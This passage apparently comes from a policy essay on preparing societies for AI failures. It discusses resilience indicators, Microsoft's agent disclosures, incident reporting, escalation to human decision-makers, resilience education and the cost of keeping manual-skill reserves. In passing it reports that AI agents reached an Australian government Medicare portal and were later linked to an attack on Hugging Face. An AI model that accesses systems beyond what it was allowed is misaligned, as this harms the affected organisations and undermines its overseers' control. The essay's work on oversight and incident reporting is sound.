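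Some of the measures were rough. Gandhi and colleagues estimated the number of security professionals by counting Australia's 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of whom probably don't work in security. They also recorded the B-minus that Claude gave Australia's emergency health plan when grading it against a NATO standard. Grading by an AI may be adequate for a prototype, but a government checking how well it could cope with AI failures should have people do the grading.

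The framework has several indicators of human capacity, including the number of specialists, emergency workers' training, AI literacy and citizens' preparedness. It has no indicator of how well people perform without AI, and Gandhi and colleagues leave over-reliance and deskilling to future work. A country could therefore improve its score by training more security staff while those staff became less able to work without AI.

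A more direct indicator for a power grid would be the number of people available to run it by hand, as a share of the number needed. Suppose manual operation takes 300 operators, 240 have passed a test without AI in the past year, and 70% of those could reach a control room within a day. The country then has 168 of the 300 operators it needs, or 56%. An unannounced drill would show whether the 70% estimate was realistic.

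Simons and colleagues adapted the framework into 16 indicators that measure what companies deploying AI agents contribute to resilience. They tested them on 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents covered resilience best where it fit the company's product strategy, as with security software and controls on agents' identities. They were weaker on commitments that could hurt the business, such as emergency shutdowns, redress for people harmed by an agent, and disclosure of incidents.

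Two of the 16 indicators come close to measuring human oversight. They cover whether high-risk decisions go to a human reviewer and whether somebody can quickly halt an agent. Neither measures whether the reviewer would recognise a bad decision. The documents show only what Microsoft discloses, and it may do more or less than that. Simons and colleagues suggest testing whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does, a good result may only reflect well-written policies.

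### Incident reports and the people who read them

Such a test would need good public records of incidents. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government. That government learned of the agents' access to its Medicare portal only when OpenAI told it.

Governments could adapt aviation's system for reporting mistakes to cover AI. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar system for AI would let a nurse report that she had caught a wrong recommendation and explain how she recognised it. However, voluntary reports can't show how common errors are, because nobody knows how many go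 unreported.

Governments need to make reporting compulsory for serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If victims could report to the same office, its staff might link a strange break-in at one company to an alert at another.

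The office would need staff who can test an AI system and read its logs themselves. Otherwise, the government would depend on developers to explain their own failures. Governments will struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Expertise also achieves little if ministers can ignore it, as they ignored their lawyers' advice on Robodebt. Governments could require a minister who rejects a safety warning to give written reasons to an independent auditor.

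### Reaching a person who can change the decision

Liu and colleagues recommend that organisations rehearse passing a doubtful case from the person using an AI system to a knowledgeable colleague and then, if necessary, to someone with the authority to decide. They also suggest measuring how long it takes to reach the right person, who may be busy. Governments could set a similar standard for how quickly people who dispute an automated decision about their taxes or benefits reach the right person, and test it by having inspectors pose as claimants.

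Human review that works on an ordinary day may still fail when a system repeats one mistake thousands of times. Suppose a benefits system sends out 40,000 wrong demands, and 50 officials can each review eight cases a day. Reviewing them all would take 100 working days, and Robodebt affected ten times as many people. Case-by-case review is too slow for errors on this scale, so officials also need the power to suspend every similar demand. The suspension could start automatically once reviewers had overturned, say, 20 of the first 100 cases.

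### What education can and can't do

The Lords committee wants schools, colleges and adult education to teach resilience skills, which would include critical thinking and information literacy, according to LBC. This teaching would reach many more people than a reserve of specialists, but research on general resilience training suggests that the effects may be small and may not last.

Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vanhove and colleagues of 37 studies of workplace resilience programmes. Overall, trained people scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than untrained people. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average trained person above about 58% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training did nothing. At later follow-ups the difference was only 0.07 standard deviations, or about 53%. One-to-one training did best on average, and computer-based courses did worse, though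 they are the cheapest to offer to a whole country.

The results for schools are similar. A 2025 review found a small average improvement of 0.17 standard deviations across the 21 randomised trials it could combine, but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

These programmes mostly tried to help people cope with stress and adversity, so their results don't measure how well people can learn to catch an AI system's mistakes. The results are still a reason not to expect much from a single course. Liu and colleagues suggest lessons closer to the skill of catching AI mistakes. Students would make their own judgement, look at an AI answer that sometimes contains a plausible error, and explain what changed their minds. The teacher would repeat the exercise with unfamiliar tasks to see whether the students had learned a general habit. A government could try this in some schools and test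 the students a year later before paying for it in every school.

### Who should pay, and for how long

The Lords committee argues that preparing for disasters is much cheaper than recovering from them, and notes that recovery from cyberattacks alone costs Britain £14.7 billion a year. That figure does not show how much of the cost any particular measure would prevent.

If a company's failure would cause the harm, it seems fair to make practice without AI a condition of its licence. The grid company could recover its $3 million by charging two million households $1.50 each per year. For training that benefits a whole industry, such as that of new dispatchers, a levy like Finland's makes more sense, because it stops a company from saving money by poaching staff its competitors have trained. Public hospitals and small councils would need money from taxes. Governments could raise part of it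 from AI companies, though those that supply hospitals would probably pass some of the cost back to them.

No country has the resources to preserve every skill. The strongest candidates for preservation are skills that take years to learn, such as surgery and grid operation, and that people would need within hours or days if AI systems failed. People must also be able to do the job fast enough to be useful. If a factory's process is too fast for anyone to control by hand, its operators should practise shutting it down safely instead.

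A rough calculation can help in doubtful cases. Suppose a reserve costs $3 million a year and would prevent $500 million of damage in a major failure. It pays for itself if such failures happen more often than about once every 170 years (500 ÷ 3). If it would prevent only $10 million of damage, failures would have to happen more often than once every three or four years. Nobody knows the true frequency, but it is easier to judge whether a failure is likely within 170 years than to estimate its exact probability.

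A few years without a major failure are a poor reason to disband a reserve. Even if the risk of one were 5% a year, ten years would pass without one about 60% of the time. Better reasons would be that another kind of backup had repeatedly worked in realistic tests, or that the equipment people practised on no longer existed. For instance, a state that has replaced its last COBOL system can stop paying for COBOL programmers. Drills may also show that the reserve can't do the job despite good training, and the money would then be better spent on another fallback.

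A government that is unsure whether it still needs a reserve could shrink it gradually, reducing the number of people on call first and the instructors and simulators last. A few instructors cost little and could train new people if shrinking the reserve turned out to be a mistake.
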